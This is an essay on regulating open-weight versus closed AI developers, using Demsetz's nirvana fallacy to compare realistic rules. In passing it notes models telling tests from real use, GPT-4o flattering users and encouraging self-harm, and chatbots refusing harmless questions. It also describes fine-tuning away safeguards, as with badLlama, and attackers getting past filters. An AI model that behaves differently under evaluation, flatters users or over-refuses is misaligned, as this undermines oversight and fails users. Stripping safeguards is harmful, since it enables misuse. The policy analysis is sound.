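# Regulating open and closed AI developers: comparing the realistic options

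## What open and closed developers control

Developers of large AI models differ in how they release them. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, keeps its models on computers that it or its partners run, and sells access to them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models as files that anyone can download. Governments can require both companies to test models before release, withdraw dangerous ones and publish safety plans. They can also hold both liable for harm and limit the chips available for training. But the same rule can affect the two companies quite differently, because Anthropic still holds its model after release, while other people have their own copies of DeepSeek's.

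### Weights and what people can do with them

The important part of DeepSeek's releases is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. As Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2025) describe in *Unbundling AI Openness*, training code running on specialised chips processes a large body of data to produce the weights. These combine with the model's architecture (the structure of the calculation) and a system prompt (standing instructions in plain text) to make a complete model. When someone uses the model through a company's service, controls such as safety filters first check the request, then the model computes an answer, and the service keeps a log. The filters and the log are separate from the weights, so a person who downloads the weights can leave the filters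 out, and any log stays on that person's own computer.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the code and training data. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or its chosen hosts, and everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. These labels fit models better than companies, because one company can release both kinds. OpenAI, which sells closed models, released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

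Much of the practical difference in control concerns fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes in his style. OpenAI's customers can fine-tune its models, but they have to put their data on OpenAI's servers and follow its rules about what the data may contain. Someone who has downloaded Llama, Meta's model family, doesn't have to do either. People have fine-tuned Llama to build specialised assistants, and also "badLlama", a version without the original's safeguards. *Open-Access AI* puts the cost of removing such safeguards at under $200 in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), downloaders can also merge the model with others, compress it to run more cheaply, connect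 it to tools so that it acts as an agent, and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge.

But engineers can do only so much with weights alone. To rebuild a model on different data or with a different architecture, they need the training data and recipes, which most developers withhold. Nobel and colleagues believe nobody outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) warns that organisations building on another developer's weights face a "dead end" if that developer stops publishing or tightens its terms.

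Hardware is another limit. Some open-weight models run on a personal device (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, 2026), but others need a data centre. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends running it on 64 or more accelerator chips, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). Most people still depend on a host for models of that size. A host is a company that stores weights for download or runs a model for customers.

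### Degrees of openness

There are several forms of access between a chat service and a fully open release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, lists seven levels of access.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| Fully closed (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing |
| Hosted access (Midjourney v7) | Use the model through one application |
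| API access (Claude 4) | Send requests from other software |
| API access to fine-tuning (GPT-5) | Adapt the model through the developer's service |
| Open weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Download, run and alter the model |
| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence (BLOOM) | Also study the data and code, within the licence |
| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use |

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it makes the weights downloadable. A developer that doesn't release the weights keeps a degree of operational control, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Releasing data and code in addition to the weights helps researchers and rival developers a good deal but takes little more control away from the developer.

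Companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" for most such models, since the training code and data are usually missing and some licences restrict use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for example, prohibited certain uses and barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta gave them a separate licence. Such terms deter people who fear a lawsuit, but badLlama's makers built it even though, according to Nobel and colleagues, it plausibly violates Meta's licence.

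### From chips to users

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single organisation controls the whole chain from a chip to an answer on a screen. A regulator therefore has some choice about which organisations to regulate.

The AI supply chain starts with chips, which Nvidia and AMD design and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes. ASML of the Netherlands supplies essential equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of plants to watch at fewer than 20, which makes the supply comparatively easy to monitor. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which rent out computing power, between the hardware and the developers. A government can ask chip sellers where the chips went and cloud companies who is renting them, whether or not the customer plans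 to publish its model's weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) credits Egan and Heim with proposing that the United States require cloud companies to check their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

During **training**, too, an open developer has as much control as a closed one over the data, the methods and the security around the weights. A regulator can ask both to report on these, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists data acquisition and safety and security practices among the areas where outsiders know too little. The choice of data matters more for an open developer, because the only protections that come with downloaded weights are those built into them. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added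 later, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Results vary, however. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and another in which it had no useful effect on gpt-oss.

A regulator can require either kind of developer to **test** a model or let outsiders test it, but the tests have to cover different things. For a closed model, it makes sense to test the whole service, including its filters, because that is what people will use. For an open-weight model, the tester has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for harm. Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned versions of the model and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

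**Release** separates open developers from closed ones. A closed developer turns on a service, perhaps for a few customers at first, and a regulator can attach conditions that apply for as long as the service runs. An open developer uploads files to a site such as Hugging Face. It too can start by giving a small group limited access, and until the upload a regulator can impose nearly all the requirements it could impose on a closed developer. Afterwards the developer can still answer questions and publish warnings, but it no longer has sole control of the model.

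A closed developer controls **hosting**, either running the model itself or contracting a few cloud companies to run it. A regulator that wants usage records, customer checks or a shutdown can go to those companies. An open-weight model can have any number of hosts. A government can order the ones within its jurisdiction to take down a file or check their customers, but when people run the model on their own machines, there is no hosting company to order. *Beyond Training* reports Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models have for this reason made control through cloud companies partly obsolete. The argument looks stronger for models that fit on a laptop than for those that need a rack of servers in a data centre.

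Fine-tuning is the usual form of **modification**. With a closed model, the provider supplies the model and the computing power, and the customer supplies data and expertise, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes. The provider can therefore inspect the data and refuse the job, and a regulator can require it to do so. This control is imperfect, since researchers have shown that tampering also works through some providers' fine-tuning services. With open weights, the modifier works alone. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A regulator can pursue the modifiers only if it can find them and they live in a country where its orders can be enforced.

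The last stage of the chain is **use**. Deployers, the organisations that fit a model to a particular purpose, often have less technical skill than its developer, yet they adapt it for the settings in which harm occurs. A regulator can ask a hospital or bank that deploys a model to report accidents, whether or not the weights are public. If the model is closed, its developer also sees the deployer's traffic, so the regulator can ask the developer for reports too.

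### Watching use and taking a model back

A closed developer controls the copies of its model, so it can monitor how people use the model and can withdraw it. Once weights are published, other people hold copies that nobody can recall. The comparison between rules for the two groups depends largely on these facts.

Every request to a closed model passes through machines run by the developer or its host, so the developer can look for suspicious patterns, limit how many requests a customer makes, close an account, or replace the model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two models,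 Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) reports that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world. Anthropic could withdraw the models quickly and completely, but it could not limit the withdrawal to the users covered by the order.

A closed developer can monitor how its model is used, which gives it a chance to notice misuse and respond, but it may not catch it. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past developers' safeguards at a high rate.

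A download, by contrast, is a complete copy that works without any further contact with the developer. Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI found a comparable fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to remove the old one, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them. Bengio and colleagues call removal from the large sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to a determined one. A closed host can also fix a fault for all its users at once, while users of an open-weight model each decide whether to install the fix. It is also hard to know how far an open-weight model has spread or what people are doing with it.

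### Benefits and risks of each form

People want open weights for the same freedom that makes them hard to police. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues stress that published weights let researchers and companies with far less money study such models and build on them. Developers have adapted open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. More people can also look for flaws, although they may not find them.

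The main risk of open weights is that malicious users can remove the safeguards and work without oversight, using models that are months behind the best closed ones. They may also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, since the provider's monitoring would make it harder to search the closed models directly. Companies that build products on open weights inherit whatever flaws the weights contain.

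Developers of closed models can monitor use centrally and fix problems quickly, and their models have usually been more capable than open ones. But outsiders have to trust the developer's claims and accept its prices. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signatories include Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. It also argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products that open weights make more valuable, but the argument about hidden failures does not depend on their motives.

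Closed weights can also be stolen. Thieves who copied a leading model's weights could remove its safeguards, and the theft would be as irreversible as an open release, but without the testing that a responsible developer does beforehand. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. They add that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

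## Why compare rules that could really exist

People arguing about open and closed AI often compare one side's best case with the other side's record, which doesn't show which group's rules would prevent more harm. A supporter of closed models can point out that the developer sees every request and can close a misuser's account, then describe an open-weight model whose safeguards somebody has removed. But closed developers miss a good deal of misuse. Supporters of open weights can likewise contrast thousands of outside researchers looking for flaws with a closed company that keeps its failures secret, though those researchers may not find the flaws.

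The American economist Harold Demsetz described this mistake in 1969, in a dispute over who should pay for inventions. He used the term "nirvana approach" for judging a real arrangement against an ideal instead of against the available alternatives. Many economists now call it the nirvana fallacy.

### Demsetz's reply to Arrow

Demsetz's *Information and Efficiency* (1969) was a reply to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that private companies would invest too little in invention because it is risky and they can't fully pass the risk on to others. Arrow concluded that "the government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would have to finance research to achieve the best allocation of resources.

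Demsetz accepted that a market falls short of the ideal, but objected that we can't infer from this whether a government would do better. Finding out requires studying how governments actually finance research. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech she gave as a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Hester Peirce retells an illustration by the economist George Stigler. Two singers enter an opera competition. The judge hears the first make mistakes and awards the prize to the second without listening to her.

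Demsetz thought the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies. In the one he called "the grass is always greener", people make the opera judge's error. They see the faults of the arrangement they have and assume the alternative lacks them.

The **"free lunch"** fallacy is treating a fault as waste without asking what it would cost to remove. Arrow had pointed to the lack of markets in what he called commodity options, contracts in which the buyer pays a fixed sum and the seller delivers a quantity of some good only if a particular event happens. With enough of these contracts, inventors could pass their risks to people more willing to bear them. But somebody has to draw up, sell and enforce the contracts. If that costs more than people gain from shifting the risk, they are better off without the market, even though they aren't fully protected against risk.

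Arrow also argued that insurance remains incomplete because insured people take less care (moral hazard). Demsetz considered this an example of the **"people could be different"** fallacy, because carelessness is a cost of insuring real people. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his comparison with mining, in which miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too costly to bring up, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. Demsetz argued that government officials dislike risk too, especially the risk of losing office. He believed that a better postal service was technically possible, but that politicians held back improvements that might eliminate postal workers' jobs.

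None of this shows that markets work better than governments. Demsetz only supposed, for the sake of argument, that marketing commodity options would cost more than it was worth. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, goes further and calls the absence of these options a market success, which would require evidence about the costs rather than a supposition. Demsetz himself could make the same mistake. According to Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Demsetz's 1967 article on property rights examined at length how hard it would be for a community to regulate land it holds in common, then recommended private ownership without estimating the cost of establishing it.

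Demsetz's alternative was to compare real institutions with one another. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) reproduces a passage in which he allows the analyst to measure every practical alternative against an ideal and choose the one likely to come closest. An analyst can therefore judge both a licensing system and a liability rule against the ideal that nobody uses a model to build a weapon, but can't assume that licensing would achieve it.

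### Coase, Komesar and the total effect

Demsetz built on *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) by the British economist Ronald Coase. Coase complained that other economists looked for a defect in the market and assumed that any measure removing it must be an improvement. He wanted them to start from the existing situation, work out everything a proposed change would do, and ask whether the result would be better or worse overall. They should count the costs of moving to the new arrangement and of running it.

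Coase gave the example of a factory whose smoke does $100 of damage a year. Suppose the government taxes the factory by that amount. A device that stops the smoke costs $90 a year, so the owner installs it. But suppose the neighbours could have avoided the damage for $40 a year, by moving or by taking precautions. The tax has then caused people to spend $50 a year more than they needed to, which an analyst who looked only at the smoke would miss. A better-designed tax might avoid this, but Coase couldn't imagine how a government would collect the necessary information about everyone's preferences.

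The same question arises along the AI supply chain. A developer, a host and a hospital using the model may each be able to prevent a particular accident, but at very different costs. A rule aimed at the developer isn't necessarily the cheapest way to prevent it, even though the developer made the model.

Coase thought that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but he wrote that it could improve matters, particularly where a problem such as smoke affects so many people that they can't easily bargain with the polluter. Many harms from AI would fall on strangers who have no contract with the developer, so this part of his argument favours considering regulation. He also listed doing nothing as one of the alternatives. In a 1964 comment that Cole quotes, he described the available choices as "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

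Most economists missed this part of Coase's work. Frischmann and Marciano (2014), in *Understanding The Problem of Social Cost*, trace how early readers concentrated on the first seven and a half pages of his 44-page article, which contain a simplified example in which bargaining costs nothing. Coase used the example to prepare for a study of real, costly arrangements, but his readers turned it into the kind of abstract model he was criticising. Frischmann and Marciano count Demsetz among the rare exceptions.

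Neil Komesar, an American legal scholar, extended the method to courts and legislatures in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994). He argued that choosing the right goal doesn't settle a policy question, because a society must also choose whether the market, the political process or the courts will pursue it. Each works badly in its own way, depending on who takes part. In Shaffer's (2013) summary, some people in markets know more than others, organised groups have more influence in politics, and many people can't afford to go to court.

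Cole recounts one of Komesar's examples, a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Epstein that courts compensate many more landowners for losses caused by regulation. Epstein blamed the power of majorities in the political process, but Komesar thought most such losses came from the influence of small organised groups. He also argued that judges could resolve only a small fraction of the claims Epstein's rule would produce, and that a judiciary large enough to handle the rest would be fundamentally different. Even landowners might do better under the faulty legislature. Cole adds that without such comparisons, policy tends to alternate between market and government, as people blame whichever they have and call for the other.

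Komesar's attention to participation is useful for thinking about AI regulation. A company with a legal department can attend every meeting of a licensing agency. The thousands of people who download and adapt a model mostly can't, and neither can the people its misuse may later harm. An agency that hears mainly from large developers may write rules that suit them, whatever the law's stated purpose.

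### Zhang's examples from AI policy

In the 2025 essay *Nirvana AI Governance*, Jiawei Zhang applies Demsetz's three fallacies to proposals for regulating AI. Some of his examples are more convincing than others.

Zhang is right that the faults of AI companies don't by themselves justify licensing, audits or supervised trials of new systems. Someone proposing a licence also has to show that the licensing agency would have enough expertise and information, and could keep up with the technology. Zhang doubts that it would. But he then states that companies facing enough market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously", without comparing this with what companies have done. He is therefore comparing a realistic regulator with an idealized market. He also weakens his claim by saying that self-regulation sometimes works, "especially" when users can see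 the improvement. A customer notices when a chatbot gives wrong answers, but may never notice that it would also help a stranger plan a cyberattack, and has little reason to pay for a fix.

Zhang is right that an unreliable AI system might still do better than the human who would otherwise make the decision, and he cites research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer a worse human judgement to a better automated one. But his examples of human involvement going wrong don't test this claim. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. Raters are subjective, as he says, but the relevant comparison is with the same model trained without them. Another is Google's Gemini chatbot, which produced pictures of a black George Washington after Google had tried to make it more inclusive. Since Google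 is a private company and was adjusting its own product, this example counts against company self-regulation at least as much as against human oversight.

Zhang's example of the free-lunch fallacy is China's 2023 measures on generative AI. He reads Article 4 as forbidding so many kinds of output that it amounts to a zero-risk standard, and says providers respond by making chatbots that refuse to answer, a result he calls "SorryGPT". Users do lose something when a rule makes a chatbot refuse a harmless question, but Zhang gives no figures for refusals and doesn't examine how strictly Chinese officials enforce the article. He compares the text of the rule with an unrestricted chatbot, but he needed to compare the rule as officials apply it with another rule they could have adopted.

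His argument about explanations is better. Some policies require an automated decision to be more transparent than any human decision, although people often can't give the true reasons for what they do. If an AI system and a loan officer do the same job, a regulator should hold them to standards that allow a fair choice between them. But a full comparison would cover how applicants can challenge a decision as well as how it was reached. An applicant can question the loan officer, complain to a manager or appeal, and the bank might not offer the same options for its software.

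The least convincing example concerns a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell to give developers of language models a legal duty to tell the truth. Zhang replies that models learn careless speech from people, and that a world without careless speech is imaginary. But a legal duty can require reasonable steps rather than perfection, as professional duties often do. Demsetz argued that policymakers must take human nature as they find it. Models are different because developers can retrain them. The proposal may still cost more than it is worth, but that is a free-lunch question, and Zhang would need to estimate the cost to answer it.

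Zhang says that he is criticising a way of reasoning, not the conclusion of any specific proposal. Read that way, the essay is sound, and its advice to compare each proposal with its alternatives and with the current situation applies equally to his confidence in markets.

### Ranking open and closed rules

The invented scores below illustrate the effect on the debate between open and closed AI. Each score represents the harm that would remain under a rule for one group of developers, so lower is better.

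| | Rule for closed developers | Rule for open developers |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal version | 2 | 4 |
| Realistic version | 6 | 5 |

Under the ideal rule for closed developers, the company detects nearly all misuse and nobody steals the weights. Under the realistic version, attackers get past the filters, and an understaffed agency relies on what the company reports. Under the ideal rule for open developers, testers identify every dangerous model before anyone uploads it. Under the realistic version, they miss some, and copies stay in circulation. The ideal rule for open developers scores worse than the ideal rule for closed ones because nobody can take back a published model if the testers make a mistake.

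A supporter of closed models can favor the closed rule by comparing its ideal version with the realistic open rule (2 against 5), and a supporter of open models can favor the open rule by comparing its ideal version with the realistic closed rule (4 against 6). Both comparisons set an ideal rule against a realistic one. When like is compared with like, the closed rule leads to less harm if both are ideal (2 against 4), but the open rule leads to less harm if both are realistic (5 against 6). A government can enact only the realistic versions, so on these numbers it should expect less harm from the open rule.

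Now suppose that better evidence raises the realistic open score from 5 to 7, perhaps because people remove safeguards more often than analysts had thought. Closed now wins among the realistic options, 6 to 7, so the method has no built-in bias toward either group. But the two misleading comparisons come out as before. The supporter of closed models still wins by 2 to 7, and the supporter of open models still wins by 4 to 6, so both could keep making their arguments without noticing that the answer had changed.

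This can happen whenever each side's ideal rule would lead to less harm than the other side's realistic one. Supporters of closed models compare an ideal rule for closed models with a realistic rule for open ones, while supporters of open models compare an ideal rule for open models with a realistic rule for closed ones. Both can be right that their ideal would lead to less harm, but neither comparison shows which of the two realistic rules would.

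Real comparisons are harder than this one. Nobody can measure the harm on a single scale, and an honest estimate might be a range such as 4 to 8 for both groups, so the analyst couldn't rank them. The scores also leave out benefits such as cheaper research and private use. A government will usually regulate both groups at once, so the rule for one can change the harm from the other. For example, a strict rule for closed services may send some customers to downloaded models.

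### Flawed rules and no rules

The table also lacks a score for passing no new rule. A dispute on the forum LessWrong among people worried about human extinction from AI depended largely on that missing score.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a 2023 post, tells four short stories about an imaginary US safety agency or strict AI laws. In one, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager makes her spend her time fixing a minor fault in face recognition because the agency's outdated rules require it. In another, the agency refuses computing power to a small group that wants to study how models work inside, while approving large requests from major AI companies and defence contractors with established government contacts. In a third, the United States shuts down its AI industry, researchers move abroad, and within one to four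 years other countries reach the same point with less concern for safety.

In the last story, which is about open models, Congress requires a licence for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Useful open models become illegal, and everyone has to buy access from a few large companies. Those companies' profits double, and the companies end up running much of the economy.

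The post presents the stories as patterns to consider and doesn't claim that all of them will happen, since some exclude others. They cover what an agency would do once it had staff, procedures and political allies, which is often left out. The related post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* says that companies would pass off dangerous new models as small improvements on old ones to avoid a costly approval process, and compares this with Boeing's 737 MAX 8. A proposal that described only the text of the rule could easily miss that risk.

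The four stories, however, cover only one side of the comparison. They describe in detail how regulation goes badly but include little about what happens without it. A reader who rejected all regulation on this evidence would repeat the opera judge's mistake, this time by choosing no regulation after examining only the problems with regulation.

The author came closer to a full comparison in a follow-up comment on open models. Banning open models would enrich the large companies they compete with, which on some views create most of the danger. Open models also let researchers practise inspecting and altering a model's weights. They tend to be specialised, which may make them less dangerous and may help societies withstand shocks. Against these benefits the author set the risks of open models, such as the difficulty of pausing development when many people hold the technology. The author also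 counted the distortions a government would cause in actually banning them, possibly including mass surveillance. A comparison that assumes a ban has no side effects omits these distortions. The author considers unlimited liability for any harm a model causes to be a ban in practice, so a legislature could effectively ban open models without explicitly prohibiting them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the main reply to arguments of this kind in the comments under *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, another post on the forum. He wrote that people who want regulation to prevent extinction already know that governments often regulate badly and that industries capture their regulators, but support it because they expect an unregulated world to be even worse. He asked the critics what they thought would happen without regulation.

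That is the right question, but a frightening answer doesn't establish his conclusion. Suppose the harm with no new rule is 9. A flawed rule that lowers it to 8 is worth having if its burdens are small enough, but one that raises it to 10 is not. A bad starting point leaves more room for improvement, but it doesn't show that a particular rule would improve anything. One participant, borrowing an argument from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, said that people who think disaster is nearly certain should allow for being wrong, because if they are, their drastic measures could do great damage. Another thought that even fairly flawed regulation would be a better start than nothing if AI developed slowly enough to give warnings, but said it depended on which regulations.

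Analysts have to compare rules one at a time because "regulation" covers everything from a requirement to report accidents to a ban on publishing weights, and the chance of making matters worse differs greatly between them. In the related post, a writer who expected AI rules to backfire conceded that a free-for-all would probably be worse in areas such as public health, even though the writer thought governments performed poorly there.

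### What governments could learn to do

A comparison of realistic rules depends on what counts as realistic, which changes over time. An agency that can't test a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability available) this year might be able to in three years, with money and trained staff. Events can also quickly change what is realistic. The June 2026 licence order to Anthropic is one sign that a government can sometimes act on a leading model at short notice.

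A feasible option is therefore a rule that an existing government could pass, staff and enforce within a stated time. Neel Guha and colleagues have examined the technical and institutional feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. The claim that licensing is unrealistic is too vague to test unless it gives a reason and a date, as in "The government could not hire enough qualified testers to license these models before 2028." People can check that claim, and perhaps do something about the shortage.

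Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues that governments should build regulatory capacity before they need it. Hiring specialists, developing tests and arranging access to information all take time. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger before starting may have only crude measures available, such as a general ban. In the example above, suppose that two years of preparation would lower the realistic score for closed developers from 6 to 4. Open developers score 5, so the original ranking would reverse. Preparation is therefore one of the options to compare, and a government can reasonably choose it before deciding whether to adopt the rule it would make possible.

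Building regulatory capacity has drawbacks too. Specialists cost money, and officials may use them for unintended purposes, as in the forum story about the agency that favoured established companies. Early preparation also matters more for open models, because the capacity has to exist before release. If a regulator learns in 2028 how to recognise a dangerous ability, it can require a closed developer to restrict a model that has been running since 2026, but it can't restrict weights that the public downloaded that year. Some people will argue that certain releases should therefore wait until the testers are ready. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how long the wait would be and what users would lose in the meantime.

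Another objection, which has some merit, is that the word "realistic" can disguise a preference for the status quo. *Logic is a Harsh Mistress* (2019), by the economist Peter Leeson, takes the reasoning to its limit and argues that existing institutions are always efficient. Leeson cites Demsetz as a forerunner and denies that this view prevents anyone from improving the world. Still, an analyst who assumes that present arrangements are efficient has little reason to examine alternatives. Milder versions of this reasoning are common. Peirce, for example, praised a proposal to exempt some small companies from an outside audit of their financial controls, because investors "might rationally decide" to do without one. They might, but Demsetz's method requires evidence that they would and that the results would be better.

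The best protection is to apply the same doubts to every option, including the present one. Doing nothing also depends on assumptions about people, for instance that developers will keep paying for safety work when competitors don't. Anyone who calls a rule unrealistic should name the obstacle. Lobbying won't remove the obstacle if no test can detect the danger, but if the obstacle is opposition from several large companies, those companies are describing their own opposition when they tell legislators that the rule can't pass.

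Ideals still help show where effort might be useful. A large gap between the ideal and realistic scores for closed developers, 2 and 6 in the example, is a reason to look at what causes it and whether better monitoring or security would narrow it. But a step toward an ideal isn't always an improvement, because a change that improves decisions in one place can worsen them elsewhere. Coase also pointed out that nobody has yet found a way to get from the present world to the ideal one.

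Peirce takes an example from *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's book about Soviet economists. In the 1960s, a computer scientist works on a program to organise potato deliveries in Moscow. The program will work if the figures are reliable and officials can really redirect the potatoes to follow its output. He hasn't had time to visit the cold stores or ride on the trucks. Similarly, a proposal to license open-weight models will work if testers can recognise a dangerous model, developers in other countries submit theirs, and hosts take down the unlicensed copies. People can investigate each of these conditions before a legislature votes.

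## Estimating whether a rule can work and what it would change

An analyst comparing rules can first ask whether a government could put each one into effect. For the feasible rules, the analyst estimates how much harm they would prevent, weighs this against their downsides, and considers whether it would be better to wait. The estimates will be rough, but people who disagree about a rule can use them to find the assumption they dispute.

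### Four tests of feasibility

A rule becomes a realistic option only when a government has the legal authority to impose it, the political support to pass it, the technical means to apply it and the administrative capacity to enforce it.

**Legal authority** can be missing even where companies already cooperate voluntarily with a similar measure. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for leading developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to a Hoover Institution analysis, the order rules out interpreting it as authorising compulsory licensing or clearance before release. To license frontier models, officials would need a different legal basis, probably a new act of Congress.

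The same order shows the limits of **political support**. It replaced a more ambitious draft, which the president withdrew because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI. That month, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Support can change within weeks, especially after an accident, so any judgement about it should include its date.

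On **technical means**, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* whether engineers have agreed methods for doing what a rule requires. Many proposals, for example, would make companies put a hidden mark in AI-generated text, but experts dispute whether anyone can do this reliably. Requiring AI systems to explain their predictions raises more problems, because existing methods struggle with the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which to use, and some make the model less accurate. Rules that rely on testing face a newer problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

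**Administrative capacity** is the government's ability to write a rule and make it work. Guha and colleagues found in 2024 that no US agency was well placed to audit AI systems. A government could rely on private auditors, but would then have to trust their independence and accuracy. The paper *Position* (2024) warns that a rule can be counterproductive if the government is short of technical research or talent.

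Guha and colleagues leave political feasibility out of their analysis to focus on design and enforcement. They acknowledge that policymakers sometimes choose an imperfect design because of political constraints. A comparison of realistic options has to account for those constraints.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Guha and colleagues apply their tests to four common proposals and find difficulties with each.

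| Proposal | Technical difficulty | Administrative difficulty | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Officials need the expertise to identify what matters and verify it | Burdens fall unevenly on companies |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Too many entries, evasion, poor coordination between agencies | Less independent evaluation |
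| Licensing | One standard has to suit many different uses | Supervising and enforcing the licences | Protection for established companies |
| Auditing | Experts may not agree on uniform criteria | Keeping auditors independent | High cost |

Regulators face different difficulties with open and closed developers. A closed developer could register a handful of models. An open-weight model may have thousands of fine-tuned descendants, whose makers may be hard to find. A register that tried to include them all would probably fail because there would be too many to track and too many ways to avoid registering. Open models are easier to access for auditors, who can download published weights without the developer's permission, while an auditor of a closed model usually depends on the company for access. But an audit that starts only after publication comes too late to stop the release.

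Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same research, points out that licensing would require a dedicated agency and clear standards, which would take months or years to establish. A legislature should therefore judge a licensing law against the models that will exist when the agency opens.

Guha and colleagues advise the US government to start by collecting reports of harmful incidents, to look for ways of overseeing private auditors, and to avoid creating a new AI "superagency". They are cautious about heavy regulation, but a light rule such as incident reporting can also fail their tests if nobody can tell which incidents involved AI.

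### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A feasible rule may still target a harm that would happen anyway. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that from closed models and existing technology. The analyst starts with a specific threat, such as a criminal sending fraudulent emails, then describes the risk without open models, the existing defences, the evidence that open models make the threat worse, and how easily people could defend against the added risk. The analyst also states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and concluded that it wasn't yet good enough to establish how much risk open models added.

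In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic, and the researchers concluded that the models would make dangerous pathogens more accessible. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They also suggested comparing how many open models, laboratories able to make pathogens and companies selling the materials there are likely to be. If models would be the most numerous, rules for laboratories and suppliers might work better.

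That objection was fair given the evidence of the time, but it doesn't settle the question for later models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Those tests didn't prove that the models would, but they do mean that a comparison between 2023's chatbots and Wikipedia is out of date.

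The answer also depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen without the proposed rule. In an invented example, a novice attempting some harmful task succeeds 10% of the time with a search engine, 16% with the best open-weight model already available, and 18% with a new one. The new model raises the success rate by eight percentage points compared with the search engine, but by only two compared with the older model.

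A decision about that one release should use the two-point figure, because the older model will still be available if the government blocks the new one. A rule for all future releases needs a different baseline. If the new model is the first of five that each add two points, the success rate will reach 26%, and the rule could affect the whole ten-point rise. An agency that approved each model because it added only two points would allow the full increase without considering the total.

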